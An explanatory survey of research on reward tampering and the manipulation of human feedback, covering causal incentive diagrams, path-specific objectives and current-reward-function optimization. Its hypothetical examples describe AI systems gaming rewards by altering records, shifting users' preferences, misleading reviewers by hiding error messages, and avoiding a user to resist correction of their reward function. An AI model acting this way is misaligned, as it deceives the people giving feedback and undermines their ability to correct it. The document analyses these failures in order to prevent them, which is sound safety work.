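# Protecting approval and feedback signals versus protecting the human who produces them

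## How a person's judgement becomes a reward

Many AI systems learn from human feedback. People rate what a system does, software turns the ratings into numbers, and training adjusts the system to raise those numbers. Designers intend the numbers to track how well the system serves the people who give the ratings. But a system can also raise them by interfering with how the ratings reach it, or by changing the person who gives them. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to do this. The proposals differ in whether they aim to protect the feedback signal or the person whose judgement it conveys.

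*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a platform for testing AI agents, illustrates the problem with an automated personal assistant. To make it useful, its designers have it learn from the user's reports of how satisfied they are. If the assistant steers the user towards addictive games, the ratings go up, because the preferences of someone who mostly wants to play the next level are easy to predict and therefore easy to satisfy. The ratings aren't forged and the satisfaction is real, but a month earlier the user might never have agreed to the change. The paper also gives subtler examples. The assistant might persuade the user that the services it can easily automate are the ones that matter most, or talk the user out of trusting a source that tends to criticise the assistant.

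The evidence that Kumar and colleagues collected on how easily a machine can do this to people is mixed. Adomavicius and colleagues showed in 2013 that recommendation algorithms can significantly shift how much people say they enjoy films and jokes. Political polarisation has been studied the most, and most large experiments up to 2020 found fairly mild effects, in both directions. The result on films and jokes is closer to the assistant's case, since the assistant learns from stated enjoyment. But it doesn't show whether people's enjoyment changed or only what they said about it, and that difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to protect the user.

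### From action to reward

The assistant is a reinforcement learning agent. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training moves it towards a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The standard formulation assumes that the agent's actions cannot interfere with the process that delivers the reward. This assumption suits a simulated game, where the scoring code is separate from the game world, but it fits the assistant poorly because the user who produces the reward is part of the world the assistant acts on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the *observed* reward, which the agent receives, from the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind.

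Several steps lie between the assistant's action and the observed reward. Say the assistant books a flight. The booking has an outcome, a certain seat at a certain price. The user sees part of that outcome, mostly through a summary that the assistant writes. From the summary the user forms a belief about how the errand went, holds the belief up against their *standards* (the preferences and values by which they rate what they think happened), and gives four stars. Software stores the four stars, and a reward function, which is a program that returns a number, converts the record into the reward:

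action → outcome → what the user sees → what the user believes → rating → record → reward

The user's standards are a separate input to the rating. Beliefs and standards together make up the user's *judgement*. The *feedback channel* is everything between that judgement and the number the agent learns from.

The agent can influence each of these links. Finding a cheaper seat improves the outcome, which is the only kind of influence the designers hoped for. Leaving the baggage fee out of the summary changes what the user sees. Everitt and colleagues give a starker example of bad input, a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to be at its destination without having driven there. The user's beliefs depend on much more than one errand, and how much false beliefs distort the feedback depends on the kind of feedback. Kumar and colleagues imagine a supervisor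 with inaccurate news sources. The supervisor's *approval* of an action, a rating that takes the action's expected consequences into account, may be badly wrong, while a reward that tracks the supervisor's bank balance stays accurate.

The addictive games influence the user's standards. The assistant might also change the rating without changing the user's judgement, by asking its question when the user is cheerful or by enlarging the user's screen so that they overlook part of the survey. An agent might also bypass the person by replacing the form that collects ratings with one that always returns the maximum, or by rewriting the reward function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

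Writers on the subject call much of this *tampering*, meaning influence by the agent that breaks the intended link between the task and the feedback. *Manipulation* is influence on a person's beliefs or standards as a means to higher feedback, in ways the person would not endorse. Authors differ on whether tampering includes influence on the person, but Kumar and colleagues include it. In their formal model, the agent puts a query $K$ to the user, whose true feedback is $D$. The agent receives only $c(S, K, D)$, where $c$ is a corruption function and $S$ is the state of the world, including the user's mind. For the assistant, true feedback means satisfaction as judged by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. The model therefore treats a change in the user's tastes and false entries in a database as the same kind of event. This is right from the learner's side, because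 training has the same effect in both cases if the feedback values are equal. But the two differ greatly for a designer deciding what to protect, because securing the database does not protect the user.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents such a chain as a graph that can be used to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximises (its utility, here the reward), and circles for everything else. Arrows into circles and diamonds stand for causal influence. Arrows into squares are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides. In the assistant's diagram, the action is a square, the reward is a diamond, and the steps between them are circles. The standards are another circle, beside the chain. One arrow leads from the action to the outcome, and each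 of the shortcuts above has its own arrow from the action directly to a later step or to the standards.

The concept that does the work is the *instrumental control incentive*, an agent's reason to influence a variable because that variable affects its objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced it for diagrams with a single decision. Write $A$ for the decision, $U$ for the utility and $X$ for the variable in question. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $pa_A$ that it may face and some alternative action $a$ such that

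$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid pa_A\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_A\,].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected utility. On the left-hand side, the agent acts as before, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under the other action. Suppose the assistant can either recommend the games or not, and its reward depends only on the user's rating, which is five stars if the user's standards have been altered and three if they haven't. The optimal policy recommends the games and gets a reward of 5. If the assistant still recommends the games but the user's standards are what they would have been without the recommendation, the reward falls to 3. The two sides differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the user's standards. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same test by splitting the decision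 into two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways. The incentive exists if the first copy still makes a difference to utility.

Often no arithmetic is necessary, because *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

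A diagram "admits" an incentive if some choice of numbers would create it, so a diagram can rule an incentive out but cannot prove that one exists. If there is no such path, no numbers could create the incentive, because the decision cannot affect the utility through $X$. If there is a path, suitable numbers always exist. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proves this by having each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that the agent's choice passes through $X$ into the utility. But other numbers may create no incentive, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. If the user in the example gives four stars whatever their standards, the diagram can keep its arrow from standards to rating even though the incentive is gone.

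Knowing that an agent has an incentive isn't enough to predict what it will do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns 1 if its user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches that preference as well as any addictive content. If the recommender can infer the preference, matching it and showing addictive content both earn 1 every time, so the reward doesn't favour a helpful policy over a manipulative one. If the recommender can't infer the preference, always showing one genre earns 0.5 on average while addictive content still earns 1, so manipulation is the only optimal policy. In both cases, the recommender's decision affects its reward through whether the user watches.

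The conclusion that a missing path means no incentive also depends on the diagram being accurate. If a designer leaves out the arrow from action to standards because nobody thought the assistant could shift the user's tastes, applying the path rule will wrongly indicate that there is no incentive there. The theorem also covers only one decision, whereas the assistant acts many times. An analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, or hold all decisions but one fixed. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the first approach hides which decision an incentive belongs to, and the second assumes that the agent's other choices would not adapt, when they might.

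### Incentive, ability and side effect

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence the variable and would gain from doing so. An earlier definition required only the gain. They object that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. In their running example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. The lecturer has no incentive to control student illness, which also affects results, because the decision does not influence it.

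In the opposite case, an agent influences something without using it to reach its goal. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurance money were coming anyway, but he still would if the car were going to burn anyway. The money is therefore an intended effect, and the loss of the car is a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical conditions for intention are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. Bob has no such incentive over the car, but his fire still destroys it.

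An assistant with no incentive to change its user's standards may still change them, because it recommends things for other reasons and people are affected by what they see. Carey's broader term, *impact incentive*, covers both instrumental and incidental influence. A design that removes only the instrumental kind works if the variable can withstand unintentional influence, and Carey leaves open when people's opinions can. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. This definition doesn't cover how well the variable withstands accidental influence.

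### Which variable to protect

By the path rule, every variable in the assistant's chain, including the outcome, admits an instrumental control incentive. The designer has to remove some of these incentives and keep others, such as the incentive to control the outcome, because an assistant with nothing to gain from the outcome of its errands would be useless.

It is easier to remove the assistant's influence on the user's standards than its influence on the user's beliefs. If a designer deletes the arrow from action to standards, the assistant's actions still affect the reward through the outcome, so it still gains by finding a cheaper seat. But good work reaches the reward only through what the user believes about it. An accurate summary and a misleading one both act through those beliefs, so removing every path through them would remove the incentive to do the task along with the incentive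 to deceive.

Everitt and colleagues address a similar difficulty for machines by giving the reward function two inputs. They write the reward as $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's parameters at that time. The agent can raise its reward through $S_t$, by doing the task, or through $\Theta_t$, by changing the parameters, and a designer can try to block the second route while leaving the first open. A person's standards play roughly the same role as $\Theta_t$, but nobody can compare them directly with an earlier copy, and people often have good reasons to revise them.

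A designer has to decide which variable in the chain to protect. The reward function is a definite object to isolate, but protecting it alone leaves open every way of influencing the reward through the user. Protecting the user's beliefs or standards comes closer to addressing what went wrong with the addictive games, but the designer must first find a way to specify what those beliefs or standards would have been without the assistant's influence.

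## Path-specific objectives and the choice of what to protect

Farquhar and colleagues propose training an agent on the effects of its actions, except those that reach the reward through a variable the designer has chosen to protect. If the designer protects the user's tastes, an assistant gets credit for recommending an addictive game only if the user would have enjoyed it with the tastes they would have had anyway. The method is the same whether the protected variable is a piece of code or a person's values. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the variable and working out what would otherwise have happened to it.

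### Delicate and stable variables

The candidates for protection are the delicate variables, or *delicate state*, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm deliberately). A variable can be subtle for different reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of people's political views, or there may be one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. Designers may know exactly what they want a reward function's code to be and still be unable to enforce it, because an altered reward function might no longer punish the alteration. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might forbid rewarding a trading agent for moving an asset's price. Designers may also leave a variable out of the reward on purpose, for instance because a second agent uses it to measure the first agent's performance.

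Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to influence it, as the addictive games showed. Removing that incentive by other means is enough only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it won't harm it. The method therefore suits variables that withstand accidents but not attacks. Farquhar and colleagues draw a parallel with computer security, where making people type a folder's name before deleting it prevents most accidental deletions but doesn't stop an attacker.

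Nobody can prove that a variable is stable in every circumstance, and one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that it isn't. Any variable that can be manipulated will fail under some behaviour, because an agent that isn't trying to influence the variable could still take the harmful actions by accident. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer needs evidence about the particular variable.

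### How the objective works

The method splits the state of the world at time $t$ into a robust part $S_t$, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part $Z_t$. The agent's action $A_t$ and both parts of the current state can affect both parts of the next state, and the reward can depend on either part.

Path-specific objectives build on path-specific effects, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. An ordinary causal effect compares what happens under an action $a$ with what happens under a default action $\bar a$. A path-specific effect makes the same comparison but includes only the influence that passes along certain arrows of the causal diagram. Along all other arrows, variables receive the values they would have had under $\bar a$. An agent with a *path-specific objective* maximises the path-specific effect of its action on its total reward, using only paths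 that avoid $Z$.

To score an action $a$, the designer first fixes a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, so that only one decision remains open. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action. Call the result $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
2. Predict everything else as it would develop if the agent took $a$, but use $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ wherever the delicate state has an influence.
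3. Add up the rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this sum, written

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

equals the path-specific objective up to a constant. The constant is the expected total reward under the default action. It is the same for every action the agent might compare, so it makes no difference to the choice.

The proposition also states that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. The proof deletes the arrows in the diagram that run from the agent's actions and from robust states to later delicate states. It must delete the arrows from robust states too, because the assistant could otherwise fill the user's news feed, which is robust state, to change the user's views. No directed path then leads from the action to $Z$, so the path rule from *Agent Incentives* excludes the incentive.

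This result applies to the trimmed diagram, because training makes the agent optimal in that diagram. In the real world, the agent's actions still affect $Z$ through the deleted arrows, but the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for what follows from those effects. This is different from rewarding the agent for keeping $Z$ constant. An assistant rewarded for keeping its user's opinions constant would have a strong incentive to control those opinions, and might hide a persuasive book from the user.

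An earlier version of the idea appears in Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits it to Chris Olah. In that version, the agent maximises its expected reward signal while ignoring any effect its actions have through the source code of the program that computes the signal. Farquhar and colleagues extend this to many time steps, in which delicate and robust states keep influencing each other.

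### What would have happened otherwise

The objective needs a *baseline*, the value the designer assumes for the protected variable when scoring an action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds.

| Baseline | Assumed course of the protected variable | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the course it would take if the agent followed a trusted default policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
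| State | the course it usually takes, according to a rule for its natural development | knowledge of how it tends to change |
| Fixed | no change from its present value | a measurement of the present value, and little expected change |

Suppose a user is slowly coming to like jazz through an evening course. With a fixed baseline, the assistant plans next month's recommendations as if the user will like jazz as much as they do today. A state baseline would include the usual effect of such a course. A policy baseline would include whatever the user would come to like under the default assistant, perhaps one that recommends music at random. But random recommendations also shape people's tastes, so a designer who chooses that default has decided that this much influence is acceptable.

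Whichever baseline the designer picks, the assumed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. If the designer instead uses the values the delicate state would actually take under the agent's own behaviour, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive returns.

### The ice cream and the river

The simplest demonstration in Farquhar and colleagues is a small simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is slow and earns a small reward. A person blocks the short route, but the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

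| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | reward 0, person falls into the river | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. In a world this simple, a designer could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the value of that plan to −1 and make the long way better. The example represents cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

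Suppose the agent instead has a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline. Because the person is on the path, the agent evaluates every plan as if they will stay there. Under that assumption the short way is worth nothing, even after barging, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. It behaves as it would have with the penalty, although nobody wrote one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. At the next step the person's present position is the river, so the baseline changes too, the short way is worth 10, and the agent takes it. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the barging penalty. Farquhar and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as desirable in many cases, and here taking the long way after an accident would help nobody. Adaptation is less appealing when the delicate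 state is a user's standards. An assistant that shifts them by accident will then serve the shifted standards, and has no incentive to help the user recover the old ones.

The payoffs also show that the objective does little to discourage barging. The agent values barging and then taking the long way at 0 + 1 = 1, the same as taking the long way at once. A slight preference for earlier rewards breaks the tie in favor of the latter. But if barging brought even a small reward of its own, the agent would barge, because the objective neither rewards nor penalizes the person's fall. The objective stops the agent from using the person's position as a means, but whether the person stays dry depends on the agent's other incentives.

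### One method for machines and minds

Farquhar and colleagues treat both reward mechanisms and users' preferences as delicate state. This lets them describe several older proposals as path-specific objectives that differ in what they protect and which baseline they use. In their framework, current-RF optimization, which judges all future outcomes by the current reward function, uses a fixed baseline for the reward function. Decoupled approval, which learns from approval of a separately sampled action, uses a kind of policy baseline.

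It is useful to describe feedback signals and people's preferences in the same terms, but they are not equally good candidates for path-specific objectives. A reward function on an isolated computer is likely to be stable, since ordinary work elsewhere won't rewrite it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable too, because they already withstand pressure from many sides. But in their own simulation of a recommender system, users' preferences drift even when the recommendations are random.

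The calculation also requires knowledge that experiments alone cannot supply, except for effects over a single time step. The robust state just after the agent's action affects later rewards directly and also affects the delicate state. To score the action, the designer must use the robust state's value under $a$ for the first effect and its value under $\bar a$ for the second. No experiment can give the robust state both values at once. A simulator can run both versions and combine them if the designer makes further assumptions about how the simulated world works.

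*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this can defeat the purpose of the method. The paper criticises an earlier version of the method, for single decisions, but the problem carries over. In its example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to maximise purchases. A new player loses to an expert with a flashy, expensive mace, wrongly concludes that the mace is better than a plain longsword, and buys a mace. To protect the player's ranking of the weapons, the designer has the algorithm predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed.

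But losing to a mace also teaches the player something about how to use one. The ranking and the skill always change together, so the algorithm has no data on players who have picked up mace skills but still rank the weapons equally, and those are the players whose purchases it has to predict. The protection works if the algorithm has learned that rankings drive purchases. But the data fit equally well with skills driving purchases, and if the algorithm has learned that instead, it will keep matching new players with mace-wielders as it would without the protection.

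In the discussion under the article, a reply on behalf of the criticised paper agreed that an agent may still influence a protected variable as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Armstrong seems right, because the absence of a path guarantees that there is no incentive only within the agent's model, and here that model is wrong in a way that no data would reveal. This problem matters for human feedback because a person's beliefs, standards and skills nearly always change together.

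Farquhar and colleagues name further obstacles. Designers have to draw a causal diagram of a world that doesn't come divided into variables, and they have to observe the protected variable at least in part, which is hard for psychological states such as beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is also a moral choice. A designer who protects a user's political views from an assistant's influence, but not their musical tastes, is judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

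*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would base part of that judgement on users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their own preferences and beliefs may change. These would limit how far a system may shift what a person wants or believes, and whether it may set their short-term wants against their longer-term values. This approach respects the differences between users, but meta-preferences are also part of a person's mind, so an assistant that gained by loosening them would have an incentive to influence them too.

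### Four ways to earn approval

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of variable. An AI system produces a piece of work, a human reviewer rates it, software records the rating, and training rewards the system according to the record. Suppose that

recorded approval = real quality + error in the reviewer's belief + shift in the reviewer's standards + alteration of the record

and that the system can choose among four acts. The numbers are purely illustrative.

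| Act | Real quality | Belief error | Shift in standards | Alteration of record | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Altering the record | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Shifting standards | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Misleading the reviewer | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

To protect one of the last three terms is to score every act as if that term had its baseline value, which is 0 here. The scores then depend on which terms the designer protects:

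| Protected | Honest work | Altering the record | Shifting standards | Misleading the reviewer | Winning act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Altering the record |
| Record | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Shifting standards |
| Standards | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Altering the record |
| Record and standards | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Misleading the reviewer |
| Record, standards and belief error | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Honest work |

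Securing the record removes the best way to cheat, so the system's best remaining option is to manipulate the reviewer. Protecting only the standards changes nothing, because the system was going to alter the record anyway. Protecting both the record and the standards makes the work worse than protecting neither, lowering the real quality of the winning act from 2 to 1.

With other numbers, the acts would rank differently, and in some cases honest work would become the most profitable act after fewer protections. But each protection removes only one source of unearned approval, and the next most profitable act may be no better.

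Protecting all three terms does not prevent the reviewer's standards from shifting. Suppose a fifth act had a real quality of 7 and also happened to shift the standards by 5. It would score 7 and beat honest work, so the system would choose it for its quality, and the standards would still shift.

### Protecting the record without cutting off good work

In the tables, protecting the record means protecting against its alteration, which is the difference between the rating the reviewer gave and the number in the database. Good work can affect the reward only through that number, so protecting the number itself would be a mistake, though an easy one to make. If the designer holds it at a baseline, all four acts get the same score and the system has no reason to do honest work or anything else.

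The designer should therefore protect the *relation* between the rating and the record. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction for an agent that can interfere with its own sensors. They write what the reward function observes as

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $S_t$ contains the features of the world that matter to the task and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features show up in the observation. In their example, an agent earns rewards for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. If a designer held the observation $O_t$ at a baseline, real diamonds would become as worthless as pictures. Holding $\Theta^O_t$ at a baseline keeps the real diamonds valuable and makes the pictures worthless. In the case of the reviewer, the equivalent of $\Theta^O_t$ is the working of the rating form and the database.

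Everitt and colleagues count a change in such a relation as tampering only if it goes outside an intended range. This allows for legitimate changes, such as when the agent turns its head and the camera shows something different, or when a reviewer corrects a typing mistake in the record. They also point out that the relation has to start from the features relevant to the task. Taping a photograph in front of a camera changes the camera's relation to the diamonds, but leaves its relation to the world as a whole intact, because the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it.

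This is manageable for ratings and records, because software can log the rating the reviewer meant to give and compare it with the database. The link between the work and the reviewer's beliefs about it is much harder to isolate.

### Separating error from belief

The reviewer's belief about the work reflects both its real quality and the reviewer's error. As with the assistant's summaries, protecting the whole belief would also remove the incentive to do good work. In the example, if the designer holds the belief, the standards and the record at their baselines, all four acts get the same score. If the designer leaves only the standards unprotected, shifting them scores highest because no other act can still raise the score.

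Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same problem in two small games. In one, a player who is either strong or weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. Ordinary training produced a player who always defended, so the opponent mistook a weak player for a strong one. With a path-specific objective that removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision, the player learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. This worked because the player still had a direct preference between defending and retreating.

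In the other game, an informed player sends a report to a partner, who bets on the value of a hidden number. The informed player usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. It can gain only by influencing the partner. When the path-specific objective removed that influence, the player learned nothing and the partner got no useful information. A human reviewer is in a similar position to the partner.

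Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a *shield*, a check that rejects any new policy that deceives the partner. With it, the player learned the best honest policy in both games. The shield tests, in every possible situation, whether the partner believes something false that the player doesn't believe. This is possible in a toy game whose rules are fully known, but doing the same for a real reviewer would require knowing both what the reviewer believes and what is true.

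That requirement can defeat the purpose of asking a reviewer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define the overestimation error of a course of events $\vec s$ as

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is its true value to the person and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is its expected value according to what the person believes after seeing part of it. This corresponds to the belief error in the example. A designer who could calculate it for every act would need to know $G$, and could use $G$ as the reward without consulting the reviewer.

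A designer who doesn't know the true value of each act might still know how reviewers form their beliefs. Lang and colleagues studied whether this is enough. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the reviewer sees only a log. If the reviewer doesn't suspect suppression strongly enough, ordinary training on the reviewer's feedback teaches the assistant to hide its errors. A learning algorithm given a model of how the reviewer interprets a log without error messages can partly correct for this.

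But it can't always correct for all of it. If a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ represents the reviewer's beliefs, with a row for each possible log and a column for each course of events that could have produced it, then the feedback depends on the true values $G$ only through the product $\mathbf{B} \cdot G$. If some change $G'$ to the values satisfies $\mathbf{B} \cdot G' = 0$, no amount of feedback can distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the two outcomes' values, and the algorithm may infer that the reviewer likes suppression. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated reviewers in four settings. The assistant learned the best policy in three of them, and they attribute one of those successes to luck.

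They also had to assume that the designer knows $\mathbf{B}$, or a close approximation, which is unrealistic for real people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) relaxes this assumption. It describes a belief as a list of how strongly the person thinks certain features are present, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the designer knows that an evaluator made this mistake, the designer can count the approval in favour of grasping balls rather than hovering in front of them.

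An inexact model of the reviewer is enough for this if it leaves no ambiguity about the values and *covers* the reviewer's beliefs, meaning that it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the exact model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether those features cover what real reviewers believe.

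## Judging plans by the current reward function

Nobody can run a copy of a reviewer, so a designer who wants to correct for the reviewer's false beliefs has to model those beliefs. A reward function is easier to handle because it is usually a program that the agent can run on situations that haven't happened yet. In *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function), the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the whole prediction with the reward function in force now, even if the plan would rewrite that function along the way.

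At time $t$, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k; \Theta_k),$$

where $m$ is the last time step and, as before, $S$ is the state of the world and $\Theta$ the reward function's parameters. A current-RF agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k; \Theta_t).$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. An agent that rewrites its reward function changes $\Theta_{t+1}$ and all later terms, none of which appear in the second sum. The agent would still score higher if $\Theta_t$ assigned higher rewards, but $\Theta_t$ is already fixed when the agent acts.

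Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. Their paper had a 2016 forerunner, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), that compared three agent designs. Self-modification was harmless for an agent that judged the future by its current utility function. It was dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then. An "ignorant" agent, which didn't consider that it might modify itself, ran a risk because it was indifferent to whether it did.

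The method depends on what Everitt and colleagues call *query access*, meaning that the agent can evaluate the reward of any state without visiting it. Planning ahead isn't enough, because many agents that plan ahead learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. Once such an agent has stumbled on a way to alter its reward program, a good predictor will forecast high rewards for doing it again. An agent with query access can instead evaluate the plan using its current reward program, which gives no extra reward for the alteration.

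### Rocks and diamonds

The standard example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

At the start, a diamond is worth 1 and a rock −1, which is what the user wants. Each of these two reward parameters has a tile on the grid, and its sign flips when the agent stands on that tile. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent gets 0 under the original settings and 2 after flipping the sign for rocks. A diamond alone gets 1. A standard agent therefore visits the rock tile and delivers both. A current-RF agent scores that plan under the original settings, which give it 0, so it delivers only the diamond.

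Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a gridworld where words on the grid spell out the reward rule and the agent can push them around. Rocks outnumbered diamonds, and the standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, while the current-RF agent left the word alone. The standard agent collected more reward but far fewer diamonds. The current-RF agent had learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds and maximised whichever the current wording rewarded, so it could switch to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

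Because of that possibility, the designer must also decide whether the agent should plan for changes to its reward function. A current-RF agent may have a different reward function tomorrow and will then act on that one, perhaps removing what it delivered today. Economists and computer scientists call such behaviour *time-inconsistent*. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-aware* if it takes its own future changes of goal into account when it plans. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do in each state under each possible reward function, and uses the results to choose its present action. A *TI-unaware* agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function, a false belief that its designers have deliberately given it.

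The difference matters most when a user wants to correct the agent. Suppose the grid holds ten diamonds and ten rocks, and the user now prefers rocks and is walking over to swap the two signs. The agent can carry on and meet the user, go round the user, or visit the rock tile so that both kinds of object count. Either detour puts the agent out of the user's reach but costs it one object of each kind that it would otherwise deliver. With these invented numbers, the agents score their options as follows:

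| | Carry on and meet the user | Go round the user | Make rocks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent would deliver | 10 rocks | 9 diamonds | 9 diamonds and 9 rocks |
| Score for a standard agent | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Score for a TI-aware agent | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| Score for a TI-unaware agent | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The standard agent tampers. Without the tile, it would accept the correction, but only because the new function happens to give slightly more reward than the detour. The TI-aware agent gains nothing by tampering, but it predicts that the correction would make it deliver rocks, which its current reward function scores at −1 each, so it avoids the user. The TI-unaware agent expects to deliver ten diamonds whether or not it meets the user, so it doesn't take the detour. The user then changes its parameters, and it delivers the rocks.

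On a causal influence diagram, the TI-aware agent's incentive follows a path from its action to the next reward function, then to its next action, and finally to the state that its current reward function will score. The TI-unaware agent believes that its later actions don't depend on the later reward function, so the diagram of its beliefs lacks this path. An incentive to preserve the reward function helps protect it against vandals and accidents, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist changes by the user. The agent can resist vandals while accepting correction only if it can tell vandals from the user.

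Everitt and colleagues call the TI-unaware agent *weakly corrigible* because it has no incentive either to stop the user from correcting it or to help. It would walk over the parameter tiles if they lay on the shortest route, and it wouldn't repair a broken channel for the user's corrections. In one of their examples, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The agent can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change its reward function, but it starts the process anyway because its current function rewards every diamond. Designers could write penalties for such acts into the reward function, but nobody has shown that this works reliably outside simple cases.

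A designer can also create the wrong kind of agent by accident. Some learning algorithms, such as SARSA, estimate an action's value from what the agent will actually do next, so they may produce TI-aware behaviour. Others, such as Q-learning, assume the agent will next take the action with the highest current estimated value, so they may produce TI-unaware behaviour.

### What has to be true of the reward function

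The argument for the TI-unaware agent relies on three assumptions about the reward function.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the function and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues mention agents that can inspect each other's code and may need to change their own reward functions to make a good contract. An agent that wants diamonds might get more of them by changing its reward function so that it keeps its promises. A similar problem would arise if a user supervised the agent less closely after seeing a reassuring reward function, since the agent would gain by displaying one.

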